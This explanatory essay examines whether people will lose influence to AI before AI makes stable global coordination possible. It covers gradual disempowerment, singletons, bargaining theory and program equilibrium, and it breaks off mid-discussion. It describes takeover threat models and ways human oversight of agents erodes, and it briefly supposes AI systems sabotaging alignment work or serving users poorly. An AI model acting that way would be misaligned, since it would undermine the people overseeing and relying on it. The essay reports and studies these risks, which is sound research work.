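# Will people lose influence before AI makes stable coordination possible?

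## The question and why the order matters

Coordination is the ability of separate parties to reach an agreement that benefits them all and to keep it. People are not very good at it on a large scale, though they have a good deal of influence over their economies, states and cultures. Advanced AI could make large agreements much easier to keep, but it could also leave people with little say in what the agreements contain. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, asked in 2025 which of these changes will come first.

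David Duvenaud raised this question in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on August 21, 2025. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, published it in January 2026 as *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*. Duvenaud said there is a period in which people have a lot of influence but coordinate poorly, and that later their influence will shrink while the ability to coordinate grows. In his view, either people help build whatever global order emerges, or competition pushes them aside and "later the machines coordinate". He is pessimistic, and puts the chance of a disastrous outcome by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent.

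Human influence is the degree to which what people want changes what economies, states and cultures do. It is weaker than control. Duvenaud thinks people have never had much control over their governments, and that governments treated people tolerably because they needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, argues that this need fades as machines replace people, so people can lose influence through ordinary competition without anyone seizing power. Noticing the problem might not be enough to stop it, the paper argues, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion, the tools people would use to resist.

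Duvenaud's best example of how badly people coordinate comes from his own field. The heads of the leading AI companies came to believe that AI might be an existential risk, and concluded that they had to join the race to matter at all. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist because the people behind them failed to get along on exactly this topic. He hopes AI itself could make better coordination possible. Wiblin described an AI system that rival powers could inspect and then trust to enforce a division of resources between them, and Duvenaud said this was what he had in mind.

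### Why parties who would gain from an agreement fail to make one

An arms race is the standard simple example. Suppose two states each have 100 units of wealth, and an arsenal costs 20. If only one state arms, it can extort 30 from the other, but if both arm, neither can extort anything.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A has 100, B has 100 | A has 70, B has 110 |
| A arms | A has 110, B has 70 | A has 80, B has 80 |

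Whatever B does, A ends up 10 units richer by arming, and the same is true for B. So both arm, and each ends up with 80 instead of the 100 they would have had if neither had armed. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, because each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Both governments can understand the table perfectly and still arm, so good advice does not solve their problem. Duvenaud makes this point about the world wars, saying that everyone may see a war coming and that their efforts to prevent it can help cause it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests instead that the First World War might not have happened had the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria understood that they were starting a total war. If Assadi is right, better forecasts would have helped a good deal in 1914, but they would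 not help the two states in the table, which already know the outcome.

A promise alone fails too, since each state gains 10 by breaking it. The states need a binding agreement, meaning one with enforcement that makes breaking it impossible or unprofitable. Here any certain penalty above 10 would be enough, but if inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be above 20. Inside a country, courts supply the penalty, but nobody can currently get a binding commitment from a sovereign state. Assadi calls this a commitment problem and counts it among the main reasons rational states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid.

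The parties to an agreement can also enforce it themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. As Assadi recounts, they limited the number of licenses, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers policed the scheme themselves, which is much easier when they can see each other's boats. Duvenaud's question is about a settlement, a large and lasting agreement on who controls which resources and by what rules. This would be harder to police because the parties would include governments with strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

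### The monkeys and the city

Wiblin put to Duvenaud the natural objection to the idea that people need to act early. By the time machines run the economy, surely somebody will have made a deal that reserves part of the Earth for people. The Earth holds a negligible share of the solar system's resources, so on this view nobody would have much reason to squeeze people out of the last bit of it.

Duvenaud answered by asking, "who are we making this deal with?" He compared people to monkeys living in a jungle next to a growing city. If the city has a unified government that wants the monkeys to survive, it can set aside a protected forest. If the city grows piecemeal without such a government, sooner or later someone living right beside the forest will have more children, want the land and have a strong incentive to take it.

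In his argument from abundance, Wiblin compares the forest with the whole city, for which a few hectares are negligible. But without a government, nobody acts for the whole city. The family at the edge of the trees compares the next hectare with its own plot, so to them a hectare is a lot. Even if every builder in the city were fond of monkeys, the forest would still be cleared. The small sacrifice for the city as a whole only helps if some party can promise to protect the forest on everyone's behalf and hold the others to that promise.

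The analogy leaves out that the monkeys never had a seat in the city government. They get their forest if the government happens to like monkeys. Taken literally, the analogy implies that it is enough for the builders to get organized, whoever they are. Duvenaud wants more than that. He grants that global coordination could well be stable once it exists, but he worries about whether human values will survive the chaos in which it forms. Unlike the monkeys, people currently have a seat in the government. They could write protections for what they value into the founding rules now, or they could depend later on the goodwill of a government in which they no longer have a say.

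A unified government can also decide to clear the forest. Duvenaud calls strong global coordination "very scary" because if the terms are bad, they get locked in and become very hard to change.

### Three events, and the orders they could come in

Duvenaud speaks of "our ability to coordinate" going up, where "our" covers two abilities. In AI-assisted human coordination, people and their institutions make and keep agreements with the help of AI. In machine coordination, AI systems make and keep agreements among themselves, whether or not people are party to them. The two may arrive at different times. The three events to put in order are the arrival of each kind of coordination and the closing of the window, when human influence falls too low to shape a settlement.

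People would do best if AI helped them coordinate while they still had influence and before machines could coordinate on their own. They would then bargain mostly with one another, using AI systems as tools, and would have plenty to offer and to withhold. Even this could go badly for most people, because some could reach a settlement in which the rest had no say. Wiblin raised the possibility that the United States and China, if they stay roughly level in AI, might split the world's resources between them and shut everybody else out.

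Suppose instead that machine coordination comes first, while people still have influence. People can still get terms, but from a worse position. AI systems that can already strike binding deals with each other have a decent outside option, which is what they get if there is no agreement with people. They also gain by waiting, because human influence is falling and they could concede less for the same deal next year. They would therefore have reason to stall, while people would want to sign quickly.

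Duvenaud fears that people will lose their influence before they can make large agreements hold. Competition would continue, people would lose their place in it, and the machines would later reach a settlement among themselves. People might even do all right, but like the monkeys, they would live on whatever the parties to the settlement chose to leave them. AI-assisted coordination among people would be of little use by then, just as an agreement among monkeys about how to share the forest would not stop people from bulldozing it.

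Machines may never coordinate well enough to end the competition, in which case people would lose influence gradually. Duvenaud considers it an open question whether any lasting global order will form.

People need the ability to coordinate well before the window closes, because negotiating an agreement takes time. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) warn in *The Choice Transition* that automated research could make everything happen very fast, which would shorten the time available. The window could also close abruptly. Duvenaud thinks the most likely scenario is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by some kind of much quicker takeover.

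The events also affect each other. A modest early agreement, such as one among leaders to halt a race to the bottom, would slow the loss of influence and leave more time to reach a bigger one. But tools that help people coordinate may also help AI systems coordinate. Duvenaud calls coordination technology "dual use" because AI systems will be able to take part in such mechanisms more easily than people will. Better coordination is his main hope, and he would probably still develop the technology faster, but he says it is not really clear whether that would help people overall.

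### The older argument about competition

The underlying worry is at least two decades old. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what free competition would do to a population of advanced minds over the long run. Some minds would devote part of their resources to things people value, such as play or conscious enjoyment, while others would devote everything to getting ahead. If the second kind reproduced faster, the first would eventually disappear, leaving a world that was still complex and intelligent but contained nothing anyone would care about. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what competition rewards.

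Someone has to carry out such a policy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers more than world government. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a powerful enough machine would count. So would a moral code whose followers favor one another, if it spread until even the holdouts found it in their interest to join. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems, including arms races. The danger is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because there are no neighbors to overtake it or take in its people, as there are with a badly run state.

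Bostrom briefly discusses timing. He notes that a state or small group with a decisive technological lead might form a singleton for its own benefit, whereas a singleton created before anyone had such a lead could have shared the gains more equally.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Global coordination was impossible in the Stone Age, and by the time anyone could conceive of it, nearly everyone was descended from farmers or lived like one, and hardly anyone was left to argue for foraging. Assadi thinks a world government is one way to avoid such a future, but strong coordination among many parties might also work, as might defenses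 so good that each community could ignore its competitors. But he points out that competition can change what the actors themselves value, and a later chance to choose would then come too late to undo the change, because the people choosing would already have the new values.

By the time stable coordination is possible, some competitors may have become parties with whom no deal can be made. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) observes that everyone in an ordinary arms race would like a way out, so nobody is inherently opposed to coordination. He then imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and burn through resources as fast as they can. A locust would not benefit from any agreement to end the race, because it wants the race itself. Nobody knows whether such agents would ever arise, but if they did, it would presumably be after a long period of unchecked competition,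 which is another reason to coordinate early.

Bostrom asked whether anything would bring competition under control, while Duvenaud asks when that will happen and who will have a say in it. These questions are separate because a friendly machine that took charge without consulting anyone would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas draw a similar distinction. They think it very likely that deliberate choice will at some point become the main force steering history, but they leave open whether people, AI systems or some blend of the two will do the choosing. Duvenaud does not insist that people keep making the decisions forever. He expects that in a good future AI would make most of them, provided that people would approve of how things were going if asked.

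## How people could lose influence without being overthrown

Duvenaud expects AI to make most decisions even in a good future, and he worries about what would then keep institutions doing what people want. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, traces the influence people have now to two sources. People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions implicitly, because institutions cannot run without them. A company that treats its workers badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its taxpayers soon runs out of money. Nobody has to organize this implicit influence, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

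AI removes people's implicit influence by doing the same work for less money. That also weakens their explicit control, because people without wages have less to spend, and a government that does not need their cooperation has less reason to honor an inconvenient vote. Institutions also reward some things that people dislike, and AI may pursue those rewards harder than people do. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and its makers know it is clickbait, but anyone who makes something longer and better loses views. None of this requires AI to disobey anyone. If every maker had a perfectly obedient AI system, the result would be more effective clickbait.

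A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today that people can still correct them when they go wrong. If that assumption is too optimistic, people have less influence to lose and are also less able to defend it.

### Work, wages and ownership

The usual reply to fears of mass unemployment is comparative advantage, the idea that people and the owners of machines can both gain from trade even if the machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or check 1,000 invoices, while a person can write 1 report or check 10 invoices. In the time it takes to write one report, the machine could check 100 invoices, but the person could check only 10. The machine's owner therefore gains by trading fewer than 100 checked invoices for a report,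 and the person gains by getting more than 10.

Duvenaud accepts this logic but thinks transaction costs will outweigh the gains from trade. In the example, each report creates a gain of 90 invoices. If the owner spends more than that on hiring the person, waiting for the report and fixing its mistakes, the trade is not worth making. He points out that companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. And comparative advantage only implies that people can earn some wage, which may be less than the price of food. If machines get so cheap that checking 100 invoices costs a cent, nobody will pay more than a cent for a report.

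Employers may feel they have no choice. Duvenaud imagines a society where everybody loves people and would prefer to give them responsibility, but letting a human surgeon operate seems as reckless as letting a child do it. Investors would see little point in funding universities, since training a person would return less than buying a machine.

People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and all of it goes to people. It then grows to 1,000 units, with 300 going to people and 700 to machines that spend it for their own purposes. People are three times as rich, but they direct 30 percent of the spending instead of all of it. This is relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer get what they need, however large the economy is. If the machines' demand for land and energy pushes the prices of both up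 tenfold, people's 300 units buy only as much land and energy as 30 units did before.

Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to come first and to feel rather pleasant, with cheap services and luxury apartments for the average person. He expects the frightening phase later, after the economy has doubled so many times that something basic runs short. He imagines a family living quietly on an acre of land while the rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same energy could run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. He cites property taxes as a precedent, since they already push old people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

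Tom Davidson, who also studies how small groups could seize power with AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that lost wages need not mean lost income. If AI systems own nothing, everything they earn goes to their owners, who are people. He also sees no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, because an owner can keep up with rivals by letting AI manage a fortune without oversight, while still holding the title to it. He does expect the wealth to end up with a small fraction of people, but he considers that a different and likelier danger.

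Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how owners would lose out, but he cites the English aristocracy as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

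The case fits some people better than others. In an AI economy, somebody with a house, some savings and a skill would be like the aristocrats, who owned the old source of wealth. The capital owners Davidson has in mind would be like the factory owners, who owned the new one. The aristocrats' decline was also slow and incomplete. Landowners with coal under their estates did very well, and the House of Lords could block legislation outright until 1911.

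Duvenaud's modern example of the same exclusion is now partly out of date. In 2025 he observed that ordinary people could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI because both were private. Anthropic has since gone public, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares, but the gains from its earlier growth went to private investors.

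Wiblin gave a stronger reply to Davidson. He doubted that AI systems would remain property forever, because some would be charismatic and campaign for rights, and many people would take their side. If the law ever let machines own wealth, they might also invest it better than people do. If machines held 1 percent of all wealth, and theirs grew by 20 percent a year while people's grew by 10 percent, they would hold half after about 53 years.

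Davidson answers that people could tax machine income at more than 50 percent. In the example, taxing away half of the machines' returns would cut their growth to 10 percent a year, and their share would stay at about 1 percent. So ownership can protect people as long as the state enforces their property rights and taxes machines on their behalf, which makes the economic argument depend on the political one.

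### Taxes, soldiers and votes

States need people for revenue, armies and a minimum of cooperation. Even North Korea has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud thinks this need for people protects them more than any form of government does. He told 80,000 Hours that he would not be very scared of a machine government that still needed people, but would be much more scared of a human government that did not need them.

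He gives examples of this need from Canada. In his account, public health officials would have preferred longer pandemic lockdowns, but the government had to let people out to run the economy. When New Brunswick closed its woods in 2025 because of the fire risk, it banned walks but allowed industrial work. Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked for weeks, which they could do because their job came with a truck. Self-driving trucks would take away both the job and this means of protest.

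Governments might also have a new reason to restrict people. If people live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, they can only get ahead by agitating for a bigger payment, and they have plenty of time to do it. Duvenaud thinks no state could tolerate that for long. Banning protests would also do the state little harm, since nobody would need to move around freely to get to work.

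Duvenaud argues that states gave people rights because they needed those people, and he takes his main example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because musket armies, which required large numbers of trained men, were beating knights and poorly armed peasants. The elites did not want an empowered population, but military competition forced them to accept one. Duvenaud infers that competition could also force states to disempower their people.

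Prussia is better evidence that military need brings people schooling than that it brings them the vote. It ordered compulsory schooling in the 18th century, but until 1918 its elections gave more weight to people who paid more tax. If military usefulness got Prussians an equal vote at all, it did so about a century and a half after it got them an education. If rights can arrive so long after a state starts to need its people, they might also last for a while after it stops needing them. Wiblin doubts that Britain would cancel its elections as soon as AI took the jobs, and Duvenaud agrees that support for democracy would fade gradually.

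Being needed also gives people only limited protection. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved. Duvenaud's claim that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" is more about survival than freedom.

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that can function without their people's work. Duvenaud says that in Saudi Arabia, the princes' many cousins hold comfortable make-work jobs but have very little political freedom, and anyone who causes trouble for Mohammed bin Salman is likely to lose at least their job. Norway had a strong democratic government that committed itself, at least in the short and medium term, to sharing the oil wealth. Both governments had oil money, so it cannot explain the difference. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, whereas Saudi Arabia found oil in 1938, six years after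 the kingdom was founded. Two countries are weak evidence, but they fit Duvenaud's view that people need to settle the rules before the windfall arrives.

Voters will still have votes, and probably a lot of money, long after the first jobs disappear, and they could use both to protect their influence. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect people's jobs, but none to have a workable way to slow automation, because competition between states would limit their options. Game theorists disagree about how much such competition would reduce welfare spending. Duvenaud adds that governments don't hold referendums on the questions they consider most important, such as whether to build nuclear weapons. Switzerland did hold a referendum on nuclear weapons in 1962, and voters rejected a constitutional ban. Wiblin was not convinced that international competition would be strong enough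 to overcome a rich population with a strong interest in keeping its rights.

Davidson grants that ordinary citizens could lose out, but cannot see how the process would disempower the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and states. Well-aligned AI would give them truthful advice about where things are heading, and each would need to make a deal with only a few others. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes promises easier to keep. In the arms race described earlier, a state that secretly arms gains 10 units once, but if its rival then arms too, it gets 80 units instead of 100 in every later round. It does better by keeping its promise as long as it values a unit in the next round at least a third as much as a unit now. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration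 of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Duvenaud offers the British monarchy as a counterexample. Kings formally owned everything, and no single event removed them, but discussion and decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the free press. A president who signs whatever AI advisers draft could lose influence in a similar way. Davidson's argument is still stronger, because kings did not have advisers who could reliably tell them they were becoming figureheads.

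His objection is not very reassuring for anyone else, though. If a few dozen people keep their influence and eight billion lose theirs, a later settlement will include humans, but almost nobody will have a say in it.

### Culture after people stop being useful

The cultural part of the argument, which is the hardest to pin down, starts from the observation that groups with harmful enough ideas used to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex. Davidson thinks this observation is one of the best points in the paper. Until now, every culture has had to keep its people alive and productive to last. Once machines do the work, a society can adopt ideas that are terrible for people without falling behind its neighbors.

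Culture could also start to develop among AI systems. They already write a good deal of what people read, and people spend more and more time talking to them. If AI systems develop lasting views of their own and talk mostly to each other, ideas that almost no person would endorse could spread among them.

Duvenaud's favorite early case happened in August 2025, shortly before his interview. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it tried to retire GPT-4o, an older model to which many users had become intensely attached. They protested so loudly that the company brought it back. Duvenaud says nobody had planned this, but people ended up directing economic resources to a particular AI model because they cared about it. He does not call it disempowerment, since people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. He is interested in the fact that people will campaign on behalf of machines, and in the possibility that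 fewer and fewer people will be making such choices later. The case looks weaker now that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which it did in February 2026, when by its own count about 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day.

Davidson replies that even if AI systems make all the films and songs, people will still decide what gets produced by choosing among them, for as long as they have the money. He also expects some self-correction, because people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. TikTok suggests that this correction can be slow, and Davidson does not regard the point as decisive.

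Duvenaud accepts that a market for human tastes will exist while people have resources, but he worries that it could be small. In an economy where machines mostly deal with machines, culture made for people might be a niche that survives because nobody has bothered to get rid of it. He also thinks that any veto people still hold would attract enormous efforts to change their minds, because persuasion would be one of the few ways for machines to get around it. The dispute therefore depends on whether people keep their wealth.

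### How one loss leads to the next

Economic power spreads into politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an analogy, because it used its profits to influence both. With AI, companies that automate might earn more and spend some of the money lobbying for lighter rules. Lighter rules would lead to more automation, and the state would come to rely on taxes from a few AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Meanwhile, people who spend their days with AI companions might start voting for AI rights, including the right to own property. That would remove the protection Davidson relies on, and AI's share of wealth could start to grow.

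Davidson himself gives the most detailed version of this story, in an attempt to make the best case for a view he doubts. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, and AI systems that do not seek power but do not quite serve their users either. Companies that deploy these systems get ahead. People like to believe that what they do is fine, so they come to think that machines may as well spend resources on their own projects, that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years, and that AI models that warn of trouble are biased. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies because they find the business repellent, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected.

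He still doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for so long. Companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If those systems were fairly trustworthy, they would probably fix the problem. If they were sabotaging the work, the world would be facing an ordinary AI takeover instead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a different assumption in gradual scenarios, which is that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their place in society. A financial crash or a wave of strikes could interrupt that progress.

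Davidson advises leaving gradual disempowerment for later. He argues that a coup might succeed before anyone could respond, but gradual disempowerment would happen visibly, so people could study it as it unfolded and respond with much better tools. He is right that people would have warning, but their ability to act on it depends on what they have lost by then. If people lose their wages first, voters can still use the state to tax and redistribute. If AI systems are already drafting the laws, staffing the police and advising most voters by the time incomes fall, people will need help from institutions that no longer respond to them.

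### What can be measured so far

If the argument is right, labor's share of income should fall. In the United States, it was about 54 percent in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. This is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence of AI's effect, because most of the decline came before modern AI. The share was above 60 percent in 2000, and economists have attributed the decline to causes ranging from globalization to the market power of large companies.

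*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides more specific evidence from young workers' employment. It used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others, even after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is what we would expect if AI replaces beginners' knowledge before that of experienced workers, but it could have other causes, such as companies hiring too many programmers during the pandemic.

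In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Both results may be correct, because an average over all ages can hide losses among beginners. Both sets of data end by mid-2025, before companies had made much use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

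People who keep their jobs might still be in charge if they supervise the machines. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on its study of more than 20 companies in four industry groups. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), in the AI applications the group examined, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required.

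Supervision only preserves influence if the supervisor can tell when something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people lose this ability as they use agents. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to click "yes" without reading. Experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. People who no longer do a task lose the skill needed to check it, and beginners may never acquire it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to handle a system's failures as the system becomes more capable.

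Mitchell and colleagues did not run a new experiment, and part of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts. They therefore make a stronger case that oversight declines than for how fast it declines. They think better design could help, for example by making agents stop for review at important moments, rotating the supervisors, and having people practice the underlying work. These measures take time, and a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip them.

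AI can weaken people's judgment outside work too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those in which users risked forming distorted beliefs, or making judgments and taking actions that were not really their own. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but with many millions of users, that is still a lot of people. Users tended to rate the troubling conversations favorably, so companies that train AI on user approval may get more of them. The paper also proposes that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If a team's output reflects the AI's values more than those of its human members, but the team works faster, it will win business anyway, and important work will drift from what people want while people are still nominally doing it.

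Music is the clearest test of Davidson's point about demand. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks got only 1 to 3 percent of streams. So AI can take over the supply of a cultural product while audiences still mostly choose work made by people.

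The comparison somewhat overstates listeners' preference for human music, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The low number of streams is partly due to a decision by a company that people still run and pay for. Deezer also found that in 2025 up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, typically because somebody had set up bots to collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams. The fraudulent streams are a tiny example of what Duvenaud fears, a market in which machines make songs for other machines to play.

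### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

None of these numbers measures human influence as a whole. In 2025 Duvenaud described a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index. His co-authors Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, were working on it with others. At the time, anyone who disagreed with the argument had to write a paper or go on a podcast. They wanted to turn the argument's vague claims into concrete questions that experts and good forecasters could put probabilities on.

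Useful delegation and lost control look much the same from outside. A minister who accepts every recommendation from an AI system may be getting exactly what she wants, faster than before, or she may no longer understand what she signs. Any count of the decisions AI makes would rise in both cases. *Who's in Charge?* draws the same distinction for individuals, noting that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a loss of power. Duvenaud once suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted disease, since a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting each other, though it could equally mean that public health had improved.

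Measuring what people want is no easier. An index has to compare what happens with what people would have chosen, and nobody has recorded that for humanity as a whole. A company can check its results against its strategy and answer to its board. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no such authority or stated goals, only goals that emerge from billions of people and countless institutions.

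Some obvious indicators of human influence would also stop working as soon as they mattered. One is the share of national income going to people. If welfare payments depend on being human, hybrids of people and machines will fight to count as human, and the share could stay high while most of the money goes to them. They might really deserve to count, in which case the high figure would be good news.

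Current living standards are weak evidence of whether people could still change course. A turkey that is fed every day grows more confident in the farmer's goodwill until the day it is slaughtered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, scored from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will lose it permanently. A country that had handed most decisions to machines but could take them back might score 0.3 and be fairly safe, while another might score 0.6 in the year before it permanently lost the ability to overrule its machines.

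This suggests measuring whether people can reverse a decision to delegate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control at this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset goals, and parts of that capacity are observable. A tax office could switch off its AI system for a week and see whether the staff can still do the work. Researchers could record how often supervisors overrule an agent and whether they were right to. Such tests would miss slow changes in what people want, but they would at least show whether a minister who delegates has an alternative.

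Kulveit and colleagues proposed simpler indicators, such as AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, the amount of culture it produces and its use in lawmaking. They did not say what level of any indicator should trigger a response. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects such metrics. They are useful for measuring how far AI has spread, but they would rise in a good future as well as a bad one.

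*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an index that Metaculus built on a contested subject, threats to American democracy. The index combines 153 forecasting questions, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election, and it rises as forecasters raise their probabilities. This works because most people agree that keeping opponents off the ballot is bad for democracy, but few events would count so clearly as a loss of human influence.

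The disempowerment index does not appear to have launched. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes: the democracy index, one on how ready the world would be for human-level AI in 2030, and one on how quickly society is adopting AI.

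## How AI could make agreements hold where people cannot

AI looks more promising for enforcing agreements than for bargaining over them. Bargaining means choosing one of the many agreements that would leave everyone better off, and enforcement is the separate problem of making sure that nobody gains by breaking it. Two children fighting over a toy have a bargaining problem. Employees who would all be happier without office politics have an enforcement problem, since they already agree on the terms but cannot make each other stick to them.

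### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 10 trillion dollars. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each side 1 trillion. On average, war is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 trillion to A and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B. Any division that gives A more than 8 and less than 10 trillion is therefore better for both than fighting. If A takes 9 trillion and B takes 1, each gets 1 trillion more than it would expect from war.

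James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let c and d be the damage war would do to A and B, as fractions of the prize's value. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c and p + d. The more destructive the war, the wider this range. Opposed interests therefore cannot explain a war between rational states. Something must stop them from finding a deal or relying on it, and Fearon finds two convincing explanations, private information and the inability to make commitments. He is less convinced that indivisible prizes explain war, because states can usually pay compensation or draw lots.

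Private information can make the range disappear. Suppose B has a secret weapon and believes it would win half the time. War now seems worth 4 trillion to B, while A still values it at 8. Satisfying both would take 12 trillion, but the prize is only 10. B could announce the weapon, but A has no reason to believe it, since B would gain from saying so even without the weapon. A demonstration would be more convincing but might show A how to defend itself. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese army, possibly because it had hidden its strength from them, while Japan's British allies judged it more accurately.

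An AI inspector could study one side's weapon, tell both sides only how likely each is to win a conflict, and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector's memory can't be erased. Getting both sides to trust the AI inspector would still be a large problem.

Now suppose both sides know the odds and agree that A gets 9 trillion and B gets 1 trillion. Once A controls nine tenths of the prize, it may be strong enough to take the rest at almost no cost. If war today cost B half a trillion instead of one trillion, fighting would be worth half a trillion to B. That is more than B can expect from a promise that A is going to break, so B would fight. A would also be worse off, since it would get 8 trillion from the war instead of 9 trillion from the deal. A would therefore gladly pay for a way to make its promise binding.

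A lottery has the same weakness. The two states could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, with A taking the whole prize on nine faces. But if A lost the roll, a war would still be worth 8 trillion to it, so it would attack anyway. To get the prize, B would have to win both the roll and the war, which happens one time in a hundred.

Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. This suggests that agreements will be harder to keep while AI is quickly changing who is strong. If human influence kept falling, AI systems would also have less reason each year to honor a deal with people.

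### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists call situations like the arms race described earlier a prisoner's dilemma, where arming is defecting and not arming is cooperating. Suppose each state leaves the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. State A submits a program that arms unless the other program is identical to it.

If B submits the same program as A, neither state arms and both keep their 100 units. If B submits anything else, A's program arms, and B ends up with at most 80. Neither state can gain by switching to a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The states do not need a court or a second round to enforce the agreement, because the programs already include the punishment.

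*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea to the 1980s. The approach works only if the two programs match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though comments don't change what a program does. Rival governments writing their own programs are unlikely to produce identical code.

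*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to face a circular problem, since each will cooperate only if the other does.

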